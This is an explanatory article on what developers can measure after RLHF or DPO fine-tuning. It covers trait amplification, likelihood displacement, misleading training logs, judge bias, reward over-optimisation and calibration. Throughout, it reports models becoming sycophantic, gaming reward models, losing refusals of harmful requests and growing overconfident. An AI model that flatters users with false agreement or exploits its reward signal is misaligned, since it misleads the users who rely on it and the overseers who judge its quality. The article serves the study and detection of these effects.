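# What to measure after preference fine-tuning a language model

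## How preference fine-tuning changes a model

Preference fine-tuning is a stage in training a language model. Developers collect pairs of answers to the same prompt, and people or another model label the better answer in each pair. The developers then adjust the language model to favour answers like the better ones. The two best-known methods are reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and direct preference optimization (DPO).

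Developers usually judge preference fine-tuning by capability benchmarks and by win rate, the share of prompts on which a judge prefers the new model's answer to another model's. A model can do well on both and still have become overconfident or too quick to agree with users. OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update in 2025 because it agreed with users too readily. The other tests a developer needs depend on how preference fine-tuning changes the probabilities of a model's answers.

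### The order of training

Pretraining comes first and usually takes most of the computing. The model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in an enormous body of text. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025), an unusually full account of one pipeline from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), reports up to 5.9 trillion tokens of pretraining, then 100 billion tokens of selected mathematics, code and question-answering material, then a shorter stage of training on long documents. These stages took about 47 days for the larger of the two models, and everything afterwards took about nine.

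A pretrained model continues text, which is different from answering a question. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives an example from Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from Meta. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the model continued with George W. Bush, then added text about the governor of Florida, an executive order and the Gregorian calendar.

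In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers train the model on example prompts with good answers, using the same next-token prediction as before, until it reliably answers in that format. Preference fine-tuning usually starts from the saved model, called the SFT checkpoint. While SFT moves the model token by token towards one given answer, preference fine-tuning uses comparisons between whole answers, which also mark an answer to avoid. Lambert describes the effect of preference fine-tuning as largely a change in style and in preferences that are hard to quantify, with a smaller gain in capability.

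A further stage, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), often follows. The model attempts tasks that a program can check, such as math problems with known answers, and training reinforces the successful attempts. The proportions of data used at each stage have changed over the years. According to Lambert, OpenAI's InstructGPT used about 10,000 examples for SFT and about 30,000 prompts for each of the two steps of RLHF in 2022. Tülu 3, an open recipe from 2024, used about a million SFT examples, a million preference pairs and 10,000 checkable prompts.

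Developers don't have to follow this order. *Rufus-Air* (2026) describes a recipe in which RLHF is the last of eight stages, after reinforcement learning on reasoning, code and tool use. *What Broke & Why* (2026) notes that builders of reasoning models and agents often skip preference tuning, and Lambert writes that the leading commercial models go through many rounds of several methods. "The SFT checkpoint" is therefore a convenient name for the usual baseline, but in a pipeline like Rufus-Air's, RLHF starts from the model produced by stage seven.

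### RLHF and DPO step by step

RLHF begins with the SFT checkpoint writing pairs of answers, which labellers compare. Developers then fit a reward model, typically a copy of the language model with an extra layer that outputs a single number, so that the difference between two answers' scores predicts the labellers' choice. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, set out the usual assumption, the Bradley–Terry model:

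probability that A beats B = 1 / (1 + exp(−(reward of A − reward of B)))

Equal scores mean an even chance. A lead of one point means that labellers pick A about 73% of the time.

Next the language model writes fresh answers to a large set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Without a brake this goes wrong, because the reward model is accurate only on text like the text that its developers fitted it to. The objective therefore has two parts:

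maximise: average reward − β × KL divergence of the new model from the starting model

The KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence measures how far the new model's probabilities have moved from the starting model's. It is estimated by sampling many answers from the new model, dividing each answer's probability under the new model by its probability under the starting model, and averaging the logarithms of these ratios. Two identical models have a divergence of zero. The number β sets the penalty for each unit of divergence, so a large β keeps the new model close to the starting model. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that as β approaches zero, the model concentrates on the highest-scoring answers among those the starting model could produce at all.

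KL divergence is averaged over the new model's answers, which makes the penalty lopsided. According to *Future Policy Approximation for Offline Reinforcement Learning in LLM Reasoning* (2025), KL divergence in this direction penalises a model for giving high probability to answers that were improbable before. The penalty for dropping old answers is small. Suppose a model drops half of its former answers, by probability, and keeps the rest in their old proportions. Its KL divergence is then log 2, or about 0.69. With β at 0.1, the penalty is less than 0.07 of a reward point, so even a slight preference for the remaining answers would outweigh it.

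Several algorithms can optimize this objective. The standard one, proximal policy optimization (PPO), trains a second network alongside the model to estimate how well an answer is likely to score, and reinforces whatever does better than expected. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which replaces that network's estimate with the average score of a group of answers the model writes to the same question (64 in that paper). Answers that score above the average become more likely, and those below it less likely. GRPO keeps a KL term and can use either a reward model or a program that checks results.

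Whatever the algorithm, the objective has an exact solution, which Rafailov and colleagues take as their starting point:

new probability of an answer ∝ starting probability × exp(reward / β)

The sign ∝ means that the results are rescaled to add up to one. DPO solves this equation for the reward, which gives β × log(new probability / starting probability) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels when two answers to the same prompt are compared. Developers can therefore replace the reward model's scores with the model's own probabilities and train directly on the labelled pairs, without a separate reward model or newly sampled answers. The quantity β × log(new probability / starting probability) is called the implicit reward. The chosen answer's implicit reward minus the rejected one's is the reward margin, which training software commonly logs. Each update pushes the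 model towards the chosen answer and away from the rejected one, most strongly on pairs that the implicit reward still ranks in the wrong order.

### Why accompanying traits grow too

The solution treats all sources of reward alike. As Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) explain in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, if the reward is a sum of contributions from separate traits, its exponential is a product with one factor per trait. Helpfulness has a factor, and so does bold type if the preferred answers happened to contain more of it.

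A small difference in reward can change a model's behaviour a lot. Suppose 10% of the starting model's answers open with a compliment to the user, the reward model scores such answers 0.1 higher than otherwise equal ones, and β is 0.1. Training multiplies the odds of a compliment, initially 1 to 9, by exp(0.1/0.1) = e ≈ 2.72, which raises the frequency to about 23%. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a lead of 0.1 means that labellers chose the complimentary version 52.5% of the time, a preference that hardly anyone reading the data would notice. With a β of 0.05, the same preference would raise the frequency to 45%. Three runs at the original β, each starting from the previous run's result, would raise it to 69%.

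This arithmetic assumes that training reaches the optimum and that compliments are unrelated to everything else that earns reward. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) keep only the first assumption. They prove that a trait becomes more frequent on a given prompt exactly when it has a positive covariance with exp(reward/β) among the starting model's answers. Under weak training pressure, this means that the trait spreads if answers with it score higher on average than answers without it. Under strong pressure, a trait with a lower average score can still spread through a few very high-scoring answers, because the exponential gives so much weight to the highest rewards. The shift also scales with p × (1 − p), where p is the trait's starting frequency, so the frequency of a trait that the model almost never or almost always shows will barely change.

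The same paper tests the prediction on sycophancy, meaning agreement with a user's false belief. Shapira and colleagues scored 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers per prompt with public reward models, and the agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts. They then sampled N answers from an SFT model and kept the highest-scoring one. As N grew, sycophancy rose on the prompts where agreeing answers had the higher average and fell on the others. Because the experiment selected among answers rather than training on them, it is better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size.

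Preference labels sometimes record which model wrote each answer rather than a judgement of the answers. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) describes 125,000 pairs in the DPO data of Olmo 3 in which the chosen answer came from a model with 32 billion parameters and the rejected one from a model in the same family with 0.6 billion. Any behaviour more common in the larger model therefore counts as preferred, whether good or bad. Weakening the association between such behaviours and the preferred label helps. In *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) added pairs of equally preferred answers to the training data and found that models then relied less on spurious features.

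A small reward bonus meant for one setting can change a model's answers in others. After GPT-5.1 launched, the word "goblin" became 175% more frequent in ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the habit to a reward meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality that users could select. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited, this reward scored answers with "goblin" or "gremlin" above answers to the same problem without them. The Nerdy setting accounted for only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but two thirds of the mentions of "goblin". During training, though, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in samples without the Nerdy prompt. Many examples with the two words also turned up in the SFT data for GPT-5.5, by which time the habit was part of the starting model.

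### Why the checkpoint just before the run is the right comparison

The same preference data can affect different models differently, so developers can't assume that a dataset's test results on one model will hold for another. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) compares two versions of a model whose pretraining ended on different text, web pages in one and safety material in the other. After SFT the two looked alike, and the safety version even refused slightly less. An identical DPO stage then cut refusals on AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, by 11.7 points in the web version and 8.4 in the safety version.

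A score for the finished model is harder still to interpret, because it combines the effects of every training stage. According to *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, the rate of sycophantic agreement in Olmo 3 7B more than doubles at DPO and stays high through RLVR. Someone who tested only the final model might well blame the reinforcement learning. In *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026), the earlier OLMo 2 7B failed 194 of 400 items on a recall test before SFT, 58 after SFT, 49 after DPO and 48 at the end of training. Someone who compared only the first and last models would credit preference fine-tuning with an improvement that happened almost entirely at SFT.

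One also can't look up which stage is usually responsible. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) measured the branching factor of OLMo 2 models, which is roughly the number of plausible continuations at each step of a text. In the 7-billion-parameter model, SFT reduced it most, by 42.3%, compared with 20.5% for DPO. In the 13-billion-parameter model, DPO reduced it by 25.6%, compared with 14.9% for SFT. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) took habits that Tülu 3 models had picked up in SFT and tracked them through the two later stages. Some grew and some shrank, generally without disappearing, and no simple rule predicted which.

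Running the same tests on the checkpoints before and after each training stage shows what changed during that stage. It doesn't show which part of the stage caused the change, because each stage combines data, method and settings. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* cautions that a difference between two public checkpoints does not isolate the effect of the training objective. Separating these factors takes experiments such as those in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026), which trained models by five routes: SFT alone, SFT then DPO, SFT then GRPO, and SFT followed by both in either order. The before-and-after comparison is enough to decide whether a run did harm. Outsiders often can't make it because most releases leave out the intermediate checkpoints, but the developer always has the model that the run started from.

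Ai2 (2026) reports that preference training made Olmo more capable in general but also more willing to comply with harmful requests. An overall score would have hidden the second change. Researchers at Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, traced part of the increase in compliance to preference pairs in which the preferred answer complied and the rejected one did not.

A before-and-after test should therefore cover the model's confidence in its answers, its agreement with users who are wrong, what it refuses, and the values and range of opinions in its answers. It should also cover safety behaviour in situations the training data didn't include, and traits that nobody thought to list, as happened with goblins at OpenAI.

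## What training logs and win rates leave out

During a DPO run, developers watch a few numbers that the training software computes only from the probabilities of the chosen and rejected answers in the preference pairs. These numbers don't cover anything else the model might write, where much of the damage can happen.

### The four numbers in a DPO log

The documentation for Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer*, an open training tool, defines four main quantities, all based on an answer's implicit reward. This is β times the change in the answer's log-probability since training began. An answer's log-probability is the sum of the logarithms of its tokens' probabilities, so −100 is an ordinary value for an answer of about a hundred tokens. The chosen reward is the average implicit reward of the chosen answers, and the rejected reward is the same average for the rejected answers. The reward margin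 is the difference between the two, and accuracy is the share of pairs in which the chosen answer has the higher implicit reward.

The loss, which training tries to lower, depends only on the margin:

loss for one pair = log(1 + exp(−margin))

At the start every margin is zero and the loss is log 2, or about 0.69. Widening the margin lowers the loss, and it makes no difference how the margin widens. Take two runs with β at 0.1, in which both answers start with a log-probability of −100:

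| | Chosen answer ends at | Rejected answer ends at | Chosen reward | Rejected reward | Margin | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run A | −110 | −140 | −1 | −4 | +3 | 0.05 |
| Run B | −90 | −120 | +1 | −2 | +3 | 0.05 |

Both runs have perfect accuracy on this pair. In run B, the chosen answer has become about 22,000 (e^10) times more likely. In run A, it has become about 22,000 times less likely, although the developer was training the model to prefer it. A developer who tracks only the loss, accuracy and margin will miss this drop, because the only sign of it is the negative chosen reward.

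Real runs can look like run A. *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) tracked GPT-2 Medium, a small older model, through a thousand passes over 100 preference pairs. The average log-probability of the chosen answers fell from −247.2 to −308.3, and that of the rejected answers fell from −258.9 to −436.9, so the gap between them widened from 11.7 to 128.6. A thousand passes is far more than people use in practice, but the fall was already 33 points after the first hundred.

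A drop of 10 in log-probability, a factor of about 22,000, may be less serious than it sounds. Spread evenly over a hundred tokens, it makes each token about 10% less likely, and a model can phrase the same good answer in many ways. Since probabilities add up to one, any probability that the chosen and rejected answers lose must go to other answers, and the harm depends on which answers gain it.

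### Likelihood displacement

By 2024, several groups had noticed that DPO often makes chosen answers less likely, and some had analysed simple cases. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, named the effect likelihood displacement and worked out where the probability goes. They call it benign if the answers that gain probability are about as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic if they are much worse.

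In their simplest experiment, Razin and colleagues used a single prompt that asked the model whether it agreed with a statement, with one-word answers. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, averaged over ten runs, and the probability of "Yes" rose. Training Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No" also lowered the probability of the preferred word, from 0.99 to 0.03, but the words that became more likely were variants such as lowercase "yes".

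This happens because a model represents each token as a vector, and tokens with related meanings tend to have related vectors. A DPO update favours tokens whose vectors point in the direction of the chosen token's vector minus the rejected token's. If the two tokens mean nearly the same thing, the subtraction cancels most of their shared meaning, and the remainder can point towards an unrelated or even opposite meaning. For longer answers, Razin and colleagues derived a similarity score from the model's internal representations of the two answers, then trained models on subsets of 512 pairs chosen by this score. The more similar the two answers in each pair were, the further the chosen answers' probability fell, while on the least similar pairs it rose. The number of characters the two answers shared didn't predict the effect.

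DPO also made models refuse harmful requests less often, even though every preference pair was meant to increase refusals and the loss fell as it should. Razin and colleagues took Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already refused most harmful requests, sampled two answers to each request and marked refusals as preferred. For more than 70% of the requests, both answers were refusals, so the model was learning to prefer one refusal to another. DPO cut its refusal rate on the training requests from 74.4% to 33.4%, with a similar drop on held-out requests. Gemma-2B-IT's rate fell from 80.5% to 54.8%.

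Filtering the training data to the 5% of pairs with the least similar answers prevented the damage. Adding an SFT term to the loss, which directly rewards the model for giving the chosen answer a high probability, also prevented it, but filtering raised refusals more. Razin and colleagues point out that DPO regularly improves general instruction-following, so displacement must often be benign.

Later studies found the effect in other settings. *DPO-Shift* (2025) observed it on test pairs as well as training pairs, so memorisation of the training examples does not explain it. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) describes probability concentrating on outputs that the model was already confident in. In a vision-language model, *ACPO* (2026) recorded a chosen reward that rose early, then fell to about +2 as the rejected reward reached −25. Nearly all of the resulting margin of 27 came from pushing the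 rejected answers down, though it could be mistaken for strong learning.

A proof in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (Pipano, Sabach and colleagues, 2026) helps explain why nothing in the loss prevents this. DPO is derived from an objective with a KL penalty that covers every possible answer. Pipano and colleagues show that the same loss follows from an objective whose penalty covers only the answers in the dataset. The best solution to that second objective leaves each of those answers with at most 1/e, or about 37%, of its starting probability, provided some answer outside the dataset would earn at least as much reward. Most datasets have only two answers per prompt, so such an answer nearly always exists.

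Another experiment trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to summarise Reddit posts. Among chosen answers that became less likely in the first pass over the data, 99.63% became even less likely in each of the next three. The DPO model's win rate against its starting model was 51.8% after one pass, 45.0% after two and 34.7% after four. With a modified loss that limits displacement (the fall in the likelihood of chosen answers), the win rate stayed at about 51% throughout. Displacement therefore coincided with worse summaries, but the comparison used one model and one dataset, and the modified loss differs from DPO in more than its effect on displacement.

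A model can lose accuracy on some tasks even when the chosen reward stays steady. Yuan (2026), in *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, added an SFT term that kept the chosen reward almost flat while training a 4-billion-parameter model on questions about company filings. More than 96% of the margin came from suppressing rejected answers. Accuracy barely changed at extracting facts from a filing (−0.55 points) and fell by 3.52 points at writing tool calls, but it fell by 30 points at sorting queries into five categories. The difference may arise because most of the preference pairs compared long prose answers, whereas the sorting task required a bare label, but Yuan had no run without the SFT term and leaves the cause open. The margin also depended on numerical precision. It reached about 7 in training, which stored the model's weights in 4 bits, but only about 3 when Yuan measured it with the uncompressed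 base model.

### Near-perfect metrics, no better answers

Accuracy is easy to misread because a pair counts as correct if the chosen answer's log-probability has risen relative to the rejected answer's since training began, even if it is still much lower. For example, if the chosen answer rises from −200 to −195 while the rejected one falls from −100 to −110, the margin is positive and the pair counts as correct, but the rejected answer's log-probability is still 85 higher.

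Something like this probably happened to a Brazilian-Portuguese model with 1.7 billion parameters. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (Menezes, Cardoso and Porto, 2026) reports three attempts to use DPO to stop the Manacá models complying with harmful requests. The first used preference pairs from an existing text collection, and the model over-optimised without improving. The second used the model's own harmful answers as the rejected responses and good refusals as the chosen ones. Training for 24 steps did almost nothing. Training for 153 steps reached an accuracy of about 1.0 and a margin of 1.03, but the model then refused none of 16 held-out harmful requests. The third attempt, on the second-generation model with about 28,000 pairs from other developers, also failed.

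Displacement can't explain the failure in the longer round of the second attempt, because the chosen reward was +0.85. With β at 0.1, this means the refusals in the data had become about 5,000 times more likely. But an answer that starts with a probability of one in a billion would still end at only about one in 200,000. Menezes and colleagues explain the failure by the difference between how the software computes its metrics and how the model generates answers. The software feeds the model the complete text of both answers and reads off their probabilities. In use, the model has to choose a first word, and if that word begins a compliant answer, a refusal rarely follows. Zero refusals in 16 requests would be consistent with a true refusal rate as high as 17%, but even that would be low for a model with perfect accuracy. SFT on written refusals finally worked, and the second-generation model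 then refused 97.2% of 218 held-out requests.

In other runs the model does change, but it learns something other than what was intended. In the Olmo 3 preference pairs from section 1, the larger of two models always supplied the chosen answer. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of data on smaller models in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*. They took an existing dataset, with answers from many models and labels from an LLM judge, and kept its prompts but regenerated all the answers with a single pair of models. Accuracy during training was about 27% higher on the single-pair data, and margins were also higher, but benchmark results were worse. For OLMo2-1B, the original data raised the average score by 4.80 points, while five single-pair datasets changed it by −0.14 on average.

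Curci and colleagues attribute the gap to differences in style that reveal which model wrote an answer. If, for example, the larger model uses bold type in 80% of its answers and the smaller one in 30%, guessing the label from bold type alone will be right 75% of the time. When all the data comes from a single pair of models, every example reinforces the same shortcut. In the pairs from Qwen3 models, the chosen answer was longer about 81% of the time, compared with 55% in the original data. The OLMo 2 pairs had no such difference in length but still gave poor results. For one OLMo 2 pair of models, a simple classifier using only formatting features of answers to math problems ranked a random chosen answer above a random rejected one 83% of the time. For another pair of models, it did so every time.

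Holding back some pairs for validation wouldn't expose the shortcut, because the held-back pairs contain the same giveaways. More varied sources do seem to weaken it. When Curci and colleagues drew answers from nine models instead of a single pair, still without a judge, average scores rose for three of the four models they trained. They didn't remove the stylistic features directly, so the evidence that style caused the poor results is indirect. They also note that Olmo 3's developers found single-pair and judge-labelled data complementary. The models Curci and colleagues trained had at most 8 billion parameters.

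Developers therefore shouldn't pick a run by its margin. Pollanen (2026), in *The Viscosity of Logic*, trained three 7-billion-parameter models at many values of β. For LLaMA-2-7B, the correlation between margin and performance on logic problems was −0.91, so choosing the β with the widest margin would have meant choosing one of the weaker models on those problems.

### Win rates and the taste of judges

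A win rate is at least based on what the model writes. Two models answer the same prompts, and a judge picks the better answer in each pair. The judge is usually another language model, because human judges are slow and expensive. AlpacaEval 2, a common test, has 805 prompts and compares each model with a strong fixed baseline.

Win rates differ in how they count ties. If a tie counts as half a win, two equally good models each score 50%. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods* (Janiak, Moska and colleagues, 2025) instead uses a win-tie rate, which gives full credit for any answer at least as good as a reference answer. Under that rule, a model identical to the reference could score 100%. No version of the win rate measures how much better or worse an answer is. A model that phrases 60 of 100 answers slightly better and gets the other 40 badly wrong can still have a win rate of 60%.

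Earlier work reviewed by Curci and colleagues found that LLM judges are biased toward longer answers, certain formatting and text that resembles their own output. These biases matter especially after preference fine-tuning, because an LLM judge has often labelled the training pairs. If that judge and the one that scores the finished model both favour long answers with headings, training on the labels will raise the win rate even if nothing else improves.

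Length-controlled scoring corrects for a judge's preference for longer answers. AlpacaEval 2's version fits a statistical model to the judge's choices, with the difference in length as one of the predictors, and then calculates what the win rate would have been if the lengths had been equal. This correction raised the win rate of Pipano and colleagues' DPO model from 24.8% to 29.6%. But the method adjusts only for length, so a judge's preference for bullet points or a confident tone still affects the result.

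*Style Outweighs Substance* (Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues, 2024) combined 19 existing benchmarks of knowledge, instruction-following and safety into SOS-Bench and compared its results with the preferences of LLM judges. The judges' preferences didn't correlate with any of the three. When four LLM judges scored style separately, the style scores had an average correlation of 0.999 with the overall scores. A developer who selects checkpoints by win rate may therefore be choosing the model with the best style, which isn't necessarily the safest.

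Stronger judge models are still unreliable on some tasks. Samanta, Shohan and colleagues, in *Style over Substance*, found that GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.0 Flash agreed with people only slightly more often than chance when judging conversations among several participants. Human ratings are imperfect too. Wu and Aji, in *Style Over Substance*, asked crowd workers, experts and language models to rate deliberately flawed answers, and answers with factual errors were rated higher than answers that were too short or ungrammatical.

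Judges seem to be more reliable when they rate one quality at a time. Janiak and colleagues had a judge rate safety, factuality and other qualities separately, and its safety verdicts matched human ones 98.4% of the time. That figure may overstate the judge's reliability, because high agreement is easier to reach when most answers deserve the same verdict. Still, a separate safety score lets a developer see when safety falls while the overall win rate rises.

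### Over-optimising the reward

RLHF has a version of the same problem, which has been measured for longer. A language model trained hard enough against a reward model will produce answers that score well without being good. Lambert writes that the training reward in such a run usually keeps climbing while scores on other tests peak and then decline. The answers often become wordy and confident without becoming more helpful.

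Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured the effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Collecting enough human judgements would have cost too much, so they let a fixed "gold" reward model play the part of the human labellers. They fitted a second reward model, the proxy, to the gold model's labels, optimised language models against the proxy, and checked the results against the gold model. As the KL divergence from the starting model grew, the gold score rose and then fell. For reinforcement learning, the curve has the form

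gold score = d × (a − b × log d), where d = √KL

with the starting model's score set to zero and with constants a and b that depend on the reward model's size and data. The score peaks when log d equals a/b − 1 and is back to zero when log d equals a/b. Whatever the constants, then, a run loses its entire gain by the time its KL reaches e², or about 7.4, times the KL at the peak, if the formula holds that far.

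In their experiments, the KL penalty described in section 1 raised the proxy score that a model could reach at a given KL, but made no measurable difference to the gold score at that KL. A penalty can therefore keep a model from moving too far from its starting point without making it any better at a given distance.

The same curve appears with DPO, even though DPO has no separate reward model to exploit. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used win rates judged by GPT-4 in place of the gold score and found that the formula fitted DPO and similar methods well, with half the error of a simple quadratic curve. Adding a length correction to the training objective changed the trade-off between KL and win rate but didn't stop the decline, and may have made it worse. Since GPT-4's judgements have biases, answer quality could have peaked before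 the win rate did.

Developers can draw this curve for their own runs. At each saved checkpoint, they sample answers to a fixed set of prompts, estimate the KL divergence from the starting model, record the average length, and score the answers with a measure that wasn't used in training. This measure can be accuracy on tasks with checkable answers, or ratings by people who didn't label the training data. The samples have to be new because the rewards in a DPO log are computed on the answers in the dataset and give little information about the KL divergence.

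A plot of the independent score against KL shows where further training stopped helping, so the developer can go back to that checkpoint. If response length rises while the score stays flat, the run is probably only getting better at matching the judge's preferences. Developers can also use the plot to compare runs with different settings, because at equal KL, the run with the higher score has gained more from the same amount of change to the model.

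Behaviour can change even when the KL divergence is small. In section 1's example, training raised the share of answers that open with a compliment from 10% to 23%. If nothing else about the answers changed, that shift adds only about 0.07 to the KL divergence, which would be easy to overlook in the total for a whole run, so finding it requires counting the compliments.

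## Calibration and admitting ignorance

A language model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. Of all the answers it gives with 80% confidence, about 80% should be correct. Calibration is separate from accuracy. A model that is right only half the time is still perfectly calibrated if its confidence is always 50%. People and software use confidence to decide which answers to check, so a model that becomes slightly more accurate but much too confident may be harder to use safely.

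The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). An evaluator sorts the answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin, and averages the gaps, giving fuller bins more weight:

ECE = sum over bins of (share of answers in the bin) × |accuracy in the bin − average confidence in the bin|

Suppose a model answers 100 questions before preference fine-tuning. It gives 50 answers with confidence 0.60, of which 60% are right, and 50 with confidence 0.90, of which 88% are right. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0 and 0.02, so expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.01, and overall accuracy is 74%. After fine-tuning, the model gives all 100 answers with confidence 0.95, and 78% are right. Accuracy has risen by four points, but ECE has risen to 0.17. Checking every answer with confidence below 0.8 would have caught 20 of the 26 errors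 before fine-tuning, but would catch none of the 22 errors after it.

Preference fine-tuning can inflate confidence without changing any answers. Suppose that, on some set of questions, the starting model gives its favourite answer a probability of 70% and one alternative 30%, and the favourite is right 70% of the time. If the reward model scores the favourite 0.2 higher and β is 0.1, the solution in section 1 multiplies the favourite's odds by e² ≈ 7.4. This raises its probability to about 95%, although it is still right only 70% of the time. Accuracy would rise too if the reward model scored correct answers higher, but not if it merely favoured the model's usual answers. Reward models may also encourage confident wording. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) cites earlier work which found that reward models tend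 to favour confident responses whether or not they are correct.

The loss used in pretraining and SFT penalises miscalibration. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) explains why. If a model is 70% confident on some set of questions but right on only 60% of them, it could lower its loss just by making those answers less likely, and training should find such an easy improvement. DPO and reward-based objectives don't penalise miscalibration in this way.

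### Reading a model's confidence

On a multiple-choice question, an evaluator can read the probabilities the model gives to the tokens A, B, C and D and rescale them to add up to one. This takes a single pass through the model, but it requires access to the probabilities, which some commercial services don't provide. It also works badly for free text. "Paris" and "It's Paris" are the same answer, but the model divides its probability between them, so the probability of either one understates the model's confidence in that answer.

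A variant avoids that problem by showing the model its finished answer and asking whether it is correct. Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, divide the probability of "Yes" as the next token by the combined probability of "Yes" and "No".

Evaluators can also ask the model to state its confidence, either as a percentage or in words ranging from "very low" to "very high". This needs no access to probabilities, and users see stated confidence. But the result depends on how the evaluator phrases the request and on who appears to have given the answer. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues showed six instruction-tuned models the same answers twice, once as the model's own reply and once as part of the user's message. The models were more confident when the answer appeared to be their own, by 18 points on average when they gave percentages and by 27 when they chose from the verbal scale.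 The probability they gave to the answer being true also rose, by 16 points. A before-and-after comparison therefore has to keep the prompt format the same.

For open-ended questions, an evaluator can instead measure how often repeated answers agree. Nakkiran and colleagues sampled 50 answers to each question, grouped them by meaning, usually with another language model, and used the largest group's share of the answers as the model's confidence. Sampling takes far more compute than reading one set of probabilities, and the grouping discards any hedging, so "probably Paris" counts the same as "Paris".

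Agreement between samples is also hard to interpret when a model reasons step by step. On grade-school math problems, pretrained models that reasoned before answering looked underconfident. Their most common answer was almost always right, but it made up well under 100% of the samples because many contained reasoning errors.

These readings can disagree. A model may have well-calibrated token probabilities and still claim to be certain of every answer, or the reverse. Developers should measure the kind of confidence their product relies on: token probabilities if software uses them to send doubtful answers for review, and stated confidence if users read it. All of these methods need questions with a correct answer, so they don't work for opinion questions, which section 7 covers.

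### What ECE misses

The choice of bins can change ECE. Suppose a model gives 50 answers with confidence 0.91, all of them right, and 50 with confidence 0.99, 45 of them right. In a single bin from 0.9 to 1.0, average confidence and accuracy are both 0.95, so ECE is zero. With a separate bin for each group, it is 0.09. Evaluators also differ on whether bins should have equal width or hold equal numbers of answers, and on whether to count only the chosen answer or every option. ECE figures from different studies are therefore not directly comparable.

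ECE also falls whenever an overconfident model becomes more accurate. If the model in the example above still gave every answer with confidence 0.95 but its accuracy rose from 78% to 85%, ECE would drop from 0.17 to 0.10, although its confidence would be no more informative.

A model can even reach an ECE of zero by giving every answer a confidence equal to its overall accuracy. The Brier score doesn't reward this trick so fully. It is the average squared difference between confidence and outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

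Brier score = average of (confidence − outcome)²

Lower is better. Because confidence is compared with the outcome of each answer, a model scores best by giving each one its true chance of being right. But the Brier score also improves as accuracy rises, so it can't replace ECE as a measure of calibration. A third measure, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. An AUROC of 0.5 means that confidence is useless for finding errors. The table applies all of these to the example, and adds a version of the new model in which every confidence has been lowered to 0.78:

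| | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the run | 74% | 0.01 | 0.173 | 0.68 |
| After the run | 78% | 0.17 | 0.201 | 0.50 |
| After the run, confidence lowered to 0.78 | 78% | 0.00 | 0.172 | 0.50 |

The corrected model has the best ECE and the best Brier score, but its confidence is no help in deciding which answers to check.

DPO can improve ECE while making AUROC worse. Xie and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on seven tasks, using SFT, DPO and GRPO on the same data. After DPO, average accuracy rose from 78.2% to 81.3% and ECE fell from 0.163 to 0.117, which looks like better calibration, but AUROC fell from 0.806 to 0.785. On grade-school math, ECE improved from 0.069 to 0.047 while AUROC dropped from 0.773 to 0.629. The model made fewer errors there, but its confidence became a much worse guide to which answers were wrong, and a developer tracking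 only ECE would have missed this.

### Evidence from before and after training

The best-known before-and-after result comes from OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), which plots GPT-4's accuracy against its confidence on part of MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. The pretrained model's points lay close to the diagonal, where confidence equals accuracy. Expected calibration error rose from 0.007 to 0.074 after post-training, which included RLHF. The pretrained and RLHF models scored equally well on average on the multiple-choice exams that OpenAI tried, so measuring accuracy alone would have missed the change. The report doesn't separate the effect of RLHF from that of the rest of post-training.

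Later models show the same pattern. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues compared pretrained and instruction-tuned versions of six Llama, Qwen and Gemma models on MMLU. Average accuracy rose from about 68% to 73%, but average ECE rose from 0.06 to 0.22 and the Brier score worsened from 0.15 to 0.23. ECE rose much less in the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 (from 0.057 to 0.109) than in the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 (from 0.062 to 0.421). Most of the increase remained when the instruction-tuned models answered without the chat format, so the format explains little of it. But the comparison covers everything done after pretraining, so SFT or later reinforcement learning could have caused some of the damage.

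Nakkiran and colleagues come closer to isolating preference fine-tuning. They measured agreement among samples for three versions of Mistral-7B: the pretrained model, the model after SFT, and the model after SFT and DPO. The DPO version was significantly miscalibrated, and the other two were better calibrated. However, the comparison covers only one model.

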